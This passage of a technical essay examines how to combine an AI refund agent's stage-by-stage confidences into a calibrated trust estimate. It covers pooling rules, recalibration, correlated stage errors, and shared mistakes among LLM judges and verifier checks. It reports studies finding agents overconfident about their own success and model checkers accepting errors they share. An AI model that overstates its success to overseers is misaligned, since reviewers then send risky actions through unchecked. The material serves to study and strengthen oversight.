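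Data are also scarcer at late stages, whichever label the team uses, because a stage's conditional chance of success can be estimated only from runs in which every earlier stage succeeded. With 1,000 fifty-stage runs and a conditional chance of 0.95 at each stage, only about 81 runs reach the last stage without a failure. The standard error (typical sampling error) of the estimated success rate is then 0.024 at the last stage, compared with 0.007 at the first. Lin and colleagues suggest that with enough labelled runs, it may be better to fit an estimate of run success directly.

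### Splitting one stage into several

The number of stages in a pipeline depends partly on how its developer describes it. A developer could split the payment stage into one that fills in the transfer form and one that submits it. Under the chain rule, the split doesn't change the pipeline's overall chance of success, provided the two new conditional chances multiply to the old one. If filling in the form has a 0.75 chance of success and submitting a correct form has a 0.80 chance, the product is still 0.60.

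A model asked about each half separately may not raise its confidence to compensate. If it reports 0.60 for both, the payment factor drops to 0.36 and the trust estimate for the whole run drops from 0.503 to 0.302, although the agent behaves as before. King and colleagues note that adding claims cannot raise the product if the existing confidences stay fixed. A developer who starts logging every tool call separately could therefore send many more refunds to human review for no good reason.

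However, the product does not depend on how the stages are grouped. Multiplying the first three confidences and then multiplying the result by the fourth still gives 0.503. The mean does depend on grouping. The mean of all four confidences is 0.858, but averaging the first three gives 0.943, and averaging that with the fourth, 0.60, gives 0.772.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who forecast politics and technology have argued for years about whether to multiply the probabilities of a long list of steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, returned to the forecast in 2016, when Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance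 of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky called the pattern the "multiple-stage fallacy" and advised against the method altogether. He mainly objects that people multiply unconditional probabilities, or condition too little on the earlier stages. For example, imagining a candidate's four wins hardly changes their view of the candidate, although seeing those wins would. He adds that people overlook other routes to the same result and avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

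A small model shows how much the conditioning can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong and a 90% chance of being weak, and that strong candidates pass any given stage with probability 95% and weak ones with probability 45%. Initially, the chance of passing any one stage is 50%, as in Silver's list. The chance of passing all six is 8.1%, about five times the 1.6% obtained by multiplying the unconditional chances. After four passes the candidate is probably strong, and the chance of passing the last two is 68%, fairly close to the 74% in the markets.

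The dispute continued over forecasts about AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Carlsmith assigned them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. A year later, Carlsmith's overall estimate was above 10%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objected that a forecaster who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three.

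Soares also estimated the chance of catastrophe from his own beliefs. He got 77% with a three-step version of the argument and 69% with Carlsmith's six steps. Carlsmith's own three-step version gave about 5%, as his six-step version had, but he had deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent. Soares's quick estimates are therefore the better guide to what happens when someone scores each step afresh, as an agent does.

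Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Yudkowsky had ridiculed his estimate of the chance that cryonics will let people frozen after death be revived. Kaufman replied that every probability in it was already conditional on the earlier steps going right. He conceded that it is "really hard" to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that such forecasts therefore deserve less trust. But he thought that working through the steps still beats guessing at the whole, and he asked for more examples before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay passed on a recollection that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Neither side offered a systematic comparison.

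Others have answered the charge by saying they did condition. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave one of their steps, producing enough computer chips, a 46% chance, and they say their unconditional forecast would have been much lower. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that such statements settle much, because someone can call a number conditional and still barely adjust it. His example gives humanity a plausible-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century.

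The chain rule is exact, so the multiplication itself can't be the fallacy. The objections are to how people choose the numbers and the stages. Carlsmith's reply to Soares is persuasive on the choice of stages. He argues that some outcomes require many separate things to happen, and that a forecaster should list exactly the steps the case contains. If a common cause links several steps, he suggests making it a separate premise. For the refund agent, that might mean replacing several vague doubts with one explicit question about whether it has understood what the customer wants.

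Unlike these forecasters, a shop can measure conditional chances instead of imagining them. Kaufman mentions conversion funnels, in which a business estimates what share of people get through each step toward a goal such as a purchase. Similarly, the shop can count how often the agent chose the right amount in past runs where it had found the right order. But multiplying such averages gives every refund the same trust estimate. To separate risky refunds from safe ones, the confidences have to respond to the details of each run, and then the shop again depends on the model to estimate each stage's chance of success, assuming the earlier stages went well.

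## If every stage is calibrated, is the combined estimate calibrated?

Even if the shop's records show that every stage's confidence is calibrated, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the product rule can all produce a miscalibrated trust estimate. Pools usually lose calibration because an average can't add up separate pieces of evidence. The product rule loses it because it assumes that stages fail independently, which isn't guaranteed by each stage being calibrated.

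### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Suppose half of a batch of disputed refunds end well, and two checkers examine each one. A checker reports 0.8 when its evidence looks good and 0.2 when it looks bad, and each checker's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent given the outcome. Both checkers are then calibrated, and 1,000 such refunds would divide like this:

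| Reports | Refunds | Successes | Success rate | Either pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 340 | 320 | 0.941 | 0.8 |
| One of each | 320 | 160 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 340 | 20 | 0.059 | 0.2 |

When both checkers report 0.8, the odds of success are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94, but any average of the two reports is 0.8. Each checker has an ECE of zero, while both pools have an ECE of 0.096.

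Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts of an event is not calibrated if its weights are fixed and positive and the forecasts ever differ. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the analysis to forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

The proof for two forecasts is short. Let Y be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, let p and q be the calibrated forecasts, and let P = wp + (1 − w)q be the pool. Among runs with forecast p, a fraction p succeed, so the average of pY over all runs equals the average of p². The same holds for q. Substituting these into the average of P(Y − P) gives

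average of P(Y − P) = w(1 − w) × average of (p − q)²

If P were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive whenever the forecasts sometimes differ. The pool still predicts the right number of successes overall, so a positive value means that runs with high pooled estimates tend to do better than predicted and runs with low ones tend to do worse. This makes the pool underconfident, especially when the forecasts disagree a lot.

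An agent's stages usually share more evidence than these two checkers do. Of the 100 ordinary refunds used earlier to compare scores, 85 succeeded. Suppose the agent forecasts 0.85 for every refund at the start and, just before payment, 0.95 for the 80 safer ones and 0.45 for the 20 riskier ones. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but a linear pool with equal weights gives 0.90 for the safer refunds, which is too low, and 0.65 for the riskier ones, which is too high.

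The logarithmic pool has a separate fault, which is that it predicts too many successes. It gives 0.912 and 0.683, for a total of 86.6 expected successes instead of 85. The linear pool of calibrated forecasts always predicts the right total, and the logarithmic pool is higher than the linear one whenever the forecasts differ and all exceed one half, so it must overpredict in that range. Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee for the logarithmic pool under log loss doesn't make it calibrated.

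In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää (2017) considers every rule whose result stays between the lowest and highest forecast, which includes both pools. Satopää proves that if a rule's result is always strictly between differing calibrated forecasts, the rule can't, in practice, use all their information. This failing differs slightly from miscalibration, since a forecast of 0.85 for every refund wastes information but is still calibrated.

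### The beta-transformed pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to compute the linear pool and then pass it through an adjustable curve. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the pool does, and two parameters, α and β, set its shape. If both are 1, the curve is a straight line and the pool stays as it was. If both are 3, a pooled value x becomes

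10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

This turns 0.8 into 0.942 and 0.2 into 0.058, and leaves 0.5 alone, which almost exactly matches the success rates for the two checkers.

The ordinary refunds need a different curve. For them, the pooled value of 0.90 should rise to 0.95, but 0.65 should fall to 0.45. Moving every estimate away from one half would raise the 0.65 as well, making the risky refunds look even safer. The estimates have to move away from the base rate of 0.85 instead. Setting α to 6 and β to 3 does this fairly well, giving 0.96 and 0.43.

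The shop would have to estimate the weights and both parameters from past outcomes, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) explains for weather forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticises the general approach of averaging under a doubtful model and then correcting the resulting bias, and warns that the correction may overfit, fitting chance patterns in the past data. For the ordinary refunds, the shop can avoid the problem by using only the forecast made just before payment, which is already calibrated.

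### Two stages and one coin

Lin and colleagues give a counterexample for the product rule. Two stages both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated at each stage. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time.

Now suppose the first stage succeeds on heads and the second on tails. A confidence of 0.5 is still calibrated at each stage and the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. Since the two pipelines report the same stage confidences, no formula that uses only those confidences can be right for both.

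The chain rule distinguishes the two pipelines because it uses the second stage's chance of success given that the first succeeded, which is 1 in one pipeline and 0 in the other. The usual calibration check doesn't detect this difference because it compares a stage's confidence with its success rate over all runs, whatever happened earlier.

Checking each stage only in runs where the earlier stages succeeded would catch the coin, but it isn't always enough. Suppose a pipeline has two stages, finding the order and paying, and half the refunds are easy and half hard. The agent correctly gives the order lookup 0.9 in easy refunds and 0.5 in hard ones, but it gives the payment 0.7 every time. After a correct lookup, the payment succeeds in 80% of easy refunds and 52% of hard ones. More easy refunds reach payment, so the overall rate is exactly 70% and the payment confidence passes the check.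 Yet the product of the two confidences is too low for easy refunds (0.63, when 72% succeed) and too high for hard ones (0.35, when 26% succeed).

The payment confidence would have to be accurate at each level of the lookup confidence. In a longer pipeline, each later stage's confidence would have to be accurate for every combination of earlier confidences. According to Lin and colleagues, finding a theorem that would guarantee a calibrated product is an open problem.

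### Agents' confidences are not calibrated to begin with

In practice, the shop can't assume calibrated stages either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before and after the attempt. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change with either an ordinary prompt or an adversarial one that told it to look for bugs first.

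| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All these averages are far too high. Across models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 0.3. The ordinary reviews also barely separated good work from bad, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. The study's 100 tasks per model are enough to establish gaps of 30 points or more, but too few to support strong conclusions about differences in AUROC.

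Newer models can have the same problem. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 300 questions that required several searches. It succeeded on 72% of them, but its forecasts of success were too high at every step, by about 0.25 on average early in the runs.

Agents can be underconfident too. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude to forecast its success during the attempt, its average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, well below its actual success rate. The forecast fell slightly further in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. Lin and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on simulated household tasks. Late in its runs, its forecasts of run success were too high by 0.42, while its confidences in single steps were too low by 0.31. A developer who knows that an agent is overconfident about the whole task therefore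 can't assume it is also overconfident about single steps.

### When two errors cancel

Overconfident stages make the product too high. Positive dependence, where stages tend to succeed or fail together, works the other way, because the run then succeeds more often than the product of the stages' true success rates. Lin and colleagues separate the two effects:

reported product − run success rate = (reported product − product of true stage rates) − (run success rate − product of true stage rates)

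One study measured the effects of overconfidence and dependence between answers in 150 chains of four unrelated school mathematics problems, which a model answered in one conversation. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The product of the reported confidences averaged 0.840, the product of the true success rates was 0.372, and the fraction of chains that succeeded was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, and dependence between answers offset only 0.048 of that.

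The errors could have cancelled completely if the model had been better calibrated. It answered about 78% of the problems correctly. If it had reported a confidence of 0.805 each time, the product would have been 0.420, and the developer would have had no reason to suspect either error. Correcting the slight overconfidence at each stage would then have lowered the trust estimate to 0.372, making it less accurate. The errors could also stop cancelling when the developer changes the model or adds stages, since either change could affect one error more than the other.

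Pools can benefit from a similar coincidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, says linear pooling sometimes improves calibration when the individual forecasters are overconfident, because averaging makes forecasts less extreme. This helps when forecasters are too sure in both directions and disagree with one another, but it can't help much when agents nearly always lean towards success. A linear pool's average forecast is the weighted average of its inputs' averages, so pooling forecasts that average 70% and 73% can't bring the average near GPT's actual success rate of 35%. When Kaddour and colleagues averaged those two sets of forecasts, the ECE was 0.37, between the 0.35 and 0.42 of the separate forecasts.

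### Recalibrating the final number

The shop can correct all these errors together by recalibrating the trust estimate itself against the outcomes of past runs. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a straight line to the log-odds, where P is the raw estimate and P′ the corrected one:

ln(P′ / (1 − P′)) = a + b ln(P / (1 − P))

The constant a shifts every estimate up or down. The slope b spreads the estimates out if it is above 1 and draws them together if it is between 0 and 1. For the two checkers, a = 0 and b = 2 turn the pooled 0.8 into 0.941.

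Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is zero and b is 1/T, where T is a positive number called the temperature. It needs less data because it fits only one number, but it can't move an estimate from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it is a poor remedy for optimistic agents. GPT solved only 35% of its tasks, but a forecast of 0.73 stays above 0.5 at any temperature.

When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. They don't report a separate set of test tasks for this fit, so 0.01 is probably too low. A low ECE is also easy to achieve, because a forecast of 0.35 for every task would have been calibrated too. It would also have had a Brier score of 0.23, much better than the 0.40 of GPT's raw forecasts.

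Recalibration needs no labels for individual stages. A developer running one of the coin pipelines would find that an estimate of 0.25 goes with a success rate of 50% or zero, depending on the pipeline, and could replace it with the observed rate without knowing why the product was wrong. But recalibration does need runs with known outcomes that resemble the ones the agent will face. In tests on 300 question-answering runs by Qwen2.5-32B, Lin and colleagues found that fitting on 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of their resamples, and fitting on 200 almost always did. If 85% of the shop's refunds succeed, 200 runs contain only about 30 failures, which isn't many for learning how often a very high estimate is wrong. King and colleagues add that labelled runs are costly to collect and can go out of date as models and tools change.

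A correction fitted to estimates from all steps can also leave large errors at some of them. Lin and colleagues fitted a single correction to forecasts from every step of those question-answering runs, using isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a line. The overall calibration error dropped from 0.125 to 0.028. Forecasts at the sixth step were still too high by 0.41, though only 15 runs lasted that long. Before the correction, early forecasts had been too low and late ones too high, and most of the data came from the early steps. The shop should therefore fit its correction only to estimates made just before payment.

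### Why recalibration can't improve the ranking

Platt scaling with a positive slope never changes the order of two runs, so the AUROC stays the same. GPT's reviews had an AUROC of 0.58 both before and after Platt scaling. A negative slope would reverse the ranking, which helps only if the original scores ranked runs worse than chance. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two runs, though it may give different estimates the same value.

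Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model that Lin and colleagues tested on the household tasks, is an extreme case. Its forecasts of success ranked runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293. Isotonic regression could only give every run nearly the same forecast. The calibration error fell below 0.001 and the AUROC rose to 0.498, so the forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which runs to check.

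A developer needs new information to rank runs better, such as other features of the run or the results of a more thorough review. Kaddour and colleagues tried such a review with an adversarial prompt, which raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the prompt lowered forecasts by 0.11 on solved tasks and 0.12 on failed ones, a nearly uniform shift that Platt scaling could have made without a second review. For Claude, it lowered them by 0.08 on solved tasks and 0.16 on failed ones, and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. The prompt seems to have added real evidence about Claude's work, but with only 100 tasks the difference could still be chance (p = 0.09).

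## What do correlated stage errors do to each rule?

The product rule underestimates the chance that all of the refund agent's stages succeed if they tend to fail in the same runs. Adding up evidence from several checkers has the opposite problem when they tend to make the same mistakes about a refund, because it overestimates the chance that the refund went well. So a developer who discovers correlated errors has to know whether each confidence is about a separate stage or about the whole refund before deciding whether the trust estimate is too low or too high.

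### Two stages

For two stages with local success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the formula

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It is zero if the stages are independent. In the two coin pipelines, it was 1 and −1. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the difference between P(both succeed) and p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

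If both stages succeed 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, both succeed with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. In 1,000 runs, that looks like this:

| | Both succeed | Only one succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 855 | 90 | 55 |

Each stage still fails in 100 runs, but the failures overlap more, so fewer runs contain a failure. The chain rule gives the same answer as counting the runs where both stages succeed. The second stage succeeds in 855 of the 900 runs where the first did, or 95%, and 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

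When two stages have different success rates, the correlation between their errors can't reach 1, so a correlation that looks weak can mean complete overlap. The refund agent misreads 2% of requests and fails at 40% of payments. Even if the payment failed in every run with a misread request, the correlation would be only 0.175. To account for this, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) also divides each correlation by the largest one that the error rates permit.

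Correlation between stage errors makes the product of the confidences wrong only if it remains after the confidences account for each run's difficulty. Suppose two stages never fail on easy refunds, and on hard ones each succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the other. If half the refunds are easy, each stage succeeds 90% of the time overall, and the correlation is 0.11. But if the agent reports 1.00 for each stage of an easy refund and 0.80 for each stage of a hard one, the products, 1.00 and 0.64, are exactly the probabilities that both stages succeed.

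### The highest and lowest possible values

Even if the shop knows nothing about the correlations, the stages' separate success rates limit the chance that all of them succeed. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

The upper bound is the success rate of the least reliable stage, because all four stages can't succeed more often than the payment does. For the lower bound, add up the failures. The chance that at least one stage fails is at most the sum of the separate failure chances, which for the refund agent is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.57. All four stages therefore succeed at least 43% of the time. In general,

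max(0, 1 − sum of (1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ smallest pᵢ

The refund agent's chance of getting every stage right is 0.43 if no two stages ever fail in the same run, and 0.60 if every run with an earlier failure also has a failed payment. The product of the stage confidences, 0.503, lies between these bounds. If the shop requires 0.90 before the agent may pay on its own, the shop doesn't need to know the correlations, because even the upper bound is too low.

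These bounds assume that the confidences are the true success rates. If payments succeed only 40% of the time, the range is 0.23 to 0.40, and the product of the reported confidences is above 0.40. The bounds are also wide for long runs. The probability that ten stages at 0.95 all succeed can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, and for twenty stages the range is 0 to 0.95. King and colleagues give bounds of this kind for the claims in their checker, but the checker reports the product.

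### A shared cause

Several stages often fail from a single cause. For example, the agent may misunderstand what the customer wants, then find the wrong order and choose the wrong amount.

Take ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time. Suppose a common cause occurs in 2.5% of runs and makes all ten stages fail, which accounts for half of each stage's failure chance. In the remaining 97.5% of runs, the stages fail independently, each with probability 0.025/0.975 = 0.0256. The chance that all ten succeed is then

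0.975 × (1 − 0.0256)¹⁰ = 0.75

| How the failures fall | Chance that all ten stages succeed |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 0.50 |
| Independently | 0.60 |
| Half of each stage's failure chance comes from a common cause | 0.75 |
| Always all ten together | 0.95 |

When a developer multiplies ten confidences of 0.95, dependence between stage errors can make the product up to 0.35 too low, but at most 0.10 too high. If far fewer than half the runs succeed, correlation can't explain the failures. Either the stage confidences are too high or the run needs something that no stage covers.

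With more than two stages, the success rate of each stage and the correlation between each pair don't determine how often all the stages succeed. In the common-cause model, each stage succeeds 95% of the time, each pair has a correlation of 0.49, and all ten stages succeed in 75% of runs. Suppose instead that runs vary continuously in difficulty, so that the ten stages share a success chance that is close to 1 in most runs and much lower in a few. If that chance follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1/19, each stage still succeeds 95% of the time and each pair's correlation is again 0.49, but all ten succeed in 86% of runs. This is one reason researchers have built estimators that model how errors spread through a run.

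If the shop can identify the common cause, it can give that cause its own factor, as Carlsmith suggested for arguments with several premises. Suppose the agent reports 0.975 for having understood the request, and 0.974 for each of the ten stages, assuming it has. Multiplying those eleven numbers gives the correct 0.75.

### How much do an agent's steps depend on one another?

Lin and colleagues extend the two-stage formula to longer runs. For a given stage, let p be its overall success rate and q its success rate when every earlier stage has succeeded. Let R be the chance that every earlier stage succeeds, and ρ the correlation between that event and the stage's own success. Then

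q − p = ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R)/R)

The product's error is at most the sum of the absolute values of these gaps over all stages after the first. For two stages at 0.9 with a correlation of 0.5, the gap is 0.05, slightly more than the product's actual error of 0.045.

The bound weakens as runs get longer, because R falls and the last factor grows. If each of twenty stages succeeds 90% of the time when all earlier stages have succeeded, a correlation of about 0.13 at every stage pushes the bound above 1. The bound is then uninformative, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

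The chains of four mathematics problems used to separate overconfidence from dependence came from a larger experiment by Lin and colleagues. In that experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered mathematics or trivia questions, in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each condition.

| Condition | Average correlation between errors | 95% interval | Chains with all four right |
|---|---|---|---|
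| Mathematics, one conversation | 0.089 | 0.023 to 0.159 | 42.0% |
| Mathematics, separate conversations | 0.000 | −0.072 to 0.086 | 38.0% |
| Trivia, one conversation | 0.001 | −0.069 to 0.086 | 29.3% |
| Trivia, separate conversations | 0.019 | −0.056 to 0.095 | 28.7% |

Only the first interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly, which could easily happen by chance in one of four tests. In that condition, the product's shortfall of 0.048 was within the bound of 0.095. For mathematics in separate conversations, the product of the true success rates was 0.392, close to the 0.380 observed. But the experiment was sure to find little dependence, because no question relied on the answer to another. By contrast, the refund agent bases the amount on the order it has just found, so a wrong order almost guarantees a wrong amount.

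Their second experiment used ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, where each action changes what the agent can do next. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 different games, with up to 50 steps per attempt. A planning program measured the distance to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that distance. Because the agent played most games several times, the researchers could compare attempts at the same game, which keeps differences in difficulty between games from inflating the correlation.

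The measured correlation between a correct step and a flawless record up to that point varies greatly with the definition of a correct step, even in the same runs. Under the loosest definition, it was 0.079 across all attempts and 0.035 (interval 0.002 to 0.067) within games. The within-game correlation was 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) when a step had to be an action that the game allowed, and 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) when it had to make progress towards the goal. In 416 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, the three definitions gave 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047), 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) and 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404), respectively.

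Weak dependence still adds up over many steps. Under the most lenient definition, the product of Qwen's step success rates after 20 steps was 0.490, while the probability that all 20 steps were correct was 0.622. The gap of 0.132 was within the bound of 0.233. At 50 steps, the product was 0.139, about half the actual probability of 0.274, and the bound had grown to 0.757.

Qwen's results after its first mistake suggest that a shared cause was partly responsible. Of the 201 attempts in which it made a mistake, Qwen later got back to its earlier distance from the goal in 60%, but only 10% succeeded, so the mistake was often a symptom of an attempt that was going badly anyway. But this comparison mixes easy and hard games, and the hard games may explain much of the result. Both models are also small, and Lin and colleagues found no other direct measurements of this kind in the research they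 surveyed.

### When the shop measures every stage on the same runs

Correlation also affects how precisely the shop can estimate the product of its stages' success rates. It estimates each rate from a limited sample of past refunds. If the sample happens to contain unusually many difficult refunds, every stage will look worse than it is, and multiplying the rates will compound the errors.

*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) calculates the effect of correlated errors on a product of two stage scores. Each score combines measures of accuracy, explainability and robustness, so it isn't a chance of success, but the same method works for success rates. In the paper's simulated pipeline, one stage checks whether an agent may take an action, and another checks afterwards whether the action matched what the first authorised. The stages scored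 0.937 and 0.862 on the same 300 test runs, for a product of 0.808.

The product of the two scores was 0.808. Their errors had a correlation of 0.31, which gave the product a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.847. Treating the errors as independent gives the same product but an interval of 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% too narrow.

The pipeline passes if the whole interval is above a required minimum, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. With a minimum of 0.77, the pipeline would pass under the narrower interval, although the correct verdict is undecided. The two intervals differ so little that the verdict is usually the same under both. The difference was larger in a second example, where two credit-scoring models tested on the same 300 loan applicants had score errors with a correlation of 0.71. Assuming independence made that interval 23.6% too narrow.

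The intervals come from drawing 2,000 random resamples of the test runs and recomputing both scores on each one. A shop could do the same with its refund records, as long as it resamples whole refunds and recalculates every stage's success rate from the same resample. The 11% figure is only an illustration, because the runs were simulated and about half contained deliberate faults.

### Counting the same evidence twice

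Correlation has the opposite effect on reports about a single event. In the earlier example, two checkers review disputed refunds, half of which end well. Each checker is right 80% of the time, and when their mistakes were independent, two reports of 0.8 meant a 0.941 chance of success.

Suppose the two stages' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The two-stage formula then gives two reports of 0.8 for 72% of good refunds (0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16) and 12% of bad ones (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). After two favourable reports, the odds of success are 72 to 12, a probability of 0.857. A logarithmic pool with a weight of 1 on each report still gives 0.941, which implies that about 6 in 100 of these refunds will be bad, when about 14 will be.

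The table compares this with two stages that each have a local confidence of 0.8 and must both succeed.

| Correlation | Both stages succeed | Product | Refund succeeds after two reports of 0.8 | Log pool, weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.857 | 0.941 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.941 |

When the correlation is 1, the second checker only repeats the first, so the pool counts one observation twice. Linear and logarithmic pools whose weights sum to 1 give 0.8 in every row, so correlated mistakes can't make them overconfident in this example.

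At a correlation of 0.5, the weights of the logarithmic pool should sum to about 1.29. A formula from survey statistics gives a similar answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses it to calculate how many independent votes n correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The two checkers are worth 2/1.5 = 1.33 independent ones. Kohli tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The models judged how the two sentences in each pair relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones (2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones.

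When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed and counted any answer that differed from the human majority's as an error, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. But three other question sets gave similar results, between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes.

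Errors can also be correlated when the same checker is asked again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses answers that must pass several checks in a row. In one example, half the answers are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. Its repeated verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

Wrong answers that pass the first check tend to be the kind that the checker misses, so the second check accepts 51% of them, and the rate rises to 74% by the fifth. After five passes, 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% that a developer who assumed independence would expect.

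If the checker never catches certain errors, more checks eventually stop helping. Suppose 85% of refunds are right and a fifth of the wrong ones pass every check. Then at most 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.2) = 96.6% of accepted refunds can be right, however many checks the shop runs.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models are poor at checking their own work. Han cites a test by Tsui (2025) in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. The shop could have a different model do the checking, but different models often make the same mistakes.

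In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, where 71 models answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models, even from different developers. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

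*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

These agreement rates apply to cases where both models are wrong. For a refund checker, the more useful figure is how often a second model accepts a false claim that the first has accepted. Gorbett and colleagues measured this by having 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false claims. They read the models' verdicts both from the text and with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity.

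Among families with several models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.30 with one type of probe. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it stayed at 8.4%. Changing family has a limited effect because it reduces only the part of the two-stage formula that depends on the correlation. The other part, the product of the models' error rates (p₁p₂), made up about half of the shared errors with the first probe. The probes shared fewer errors than the text verdicts did, 9.1% against 13.3% when both called equally many claims true, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate.

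Their method for detecting shared errors needs no labels. It gives each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Across three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the lower bounds the method could prove for this error rate ranged from 2% to 11%. For a refund, the shop could ask both models whether the customer is owed the chosen amount and, separately, whether the customer is owed a different amount.

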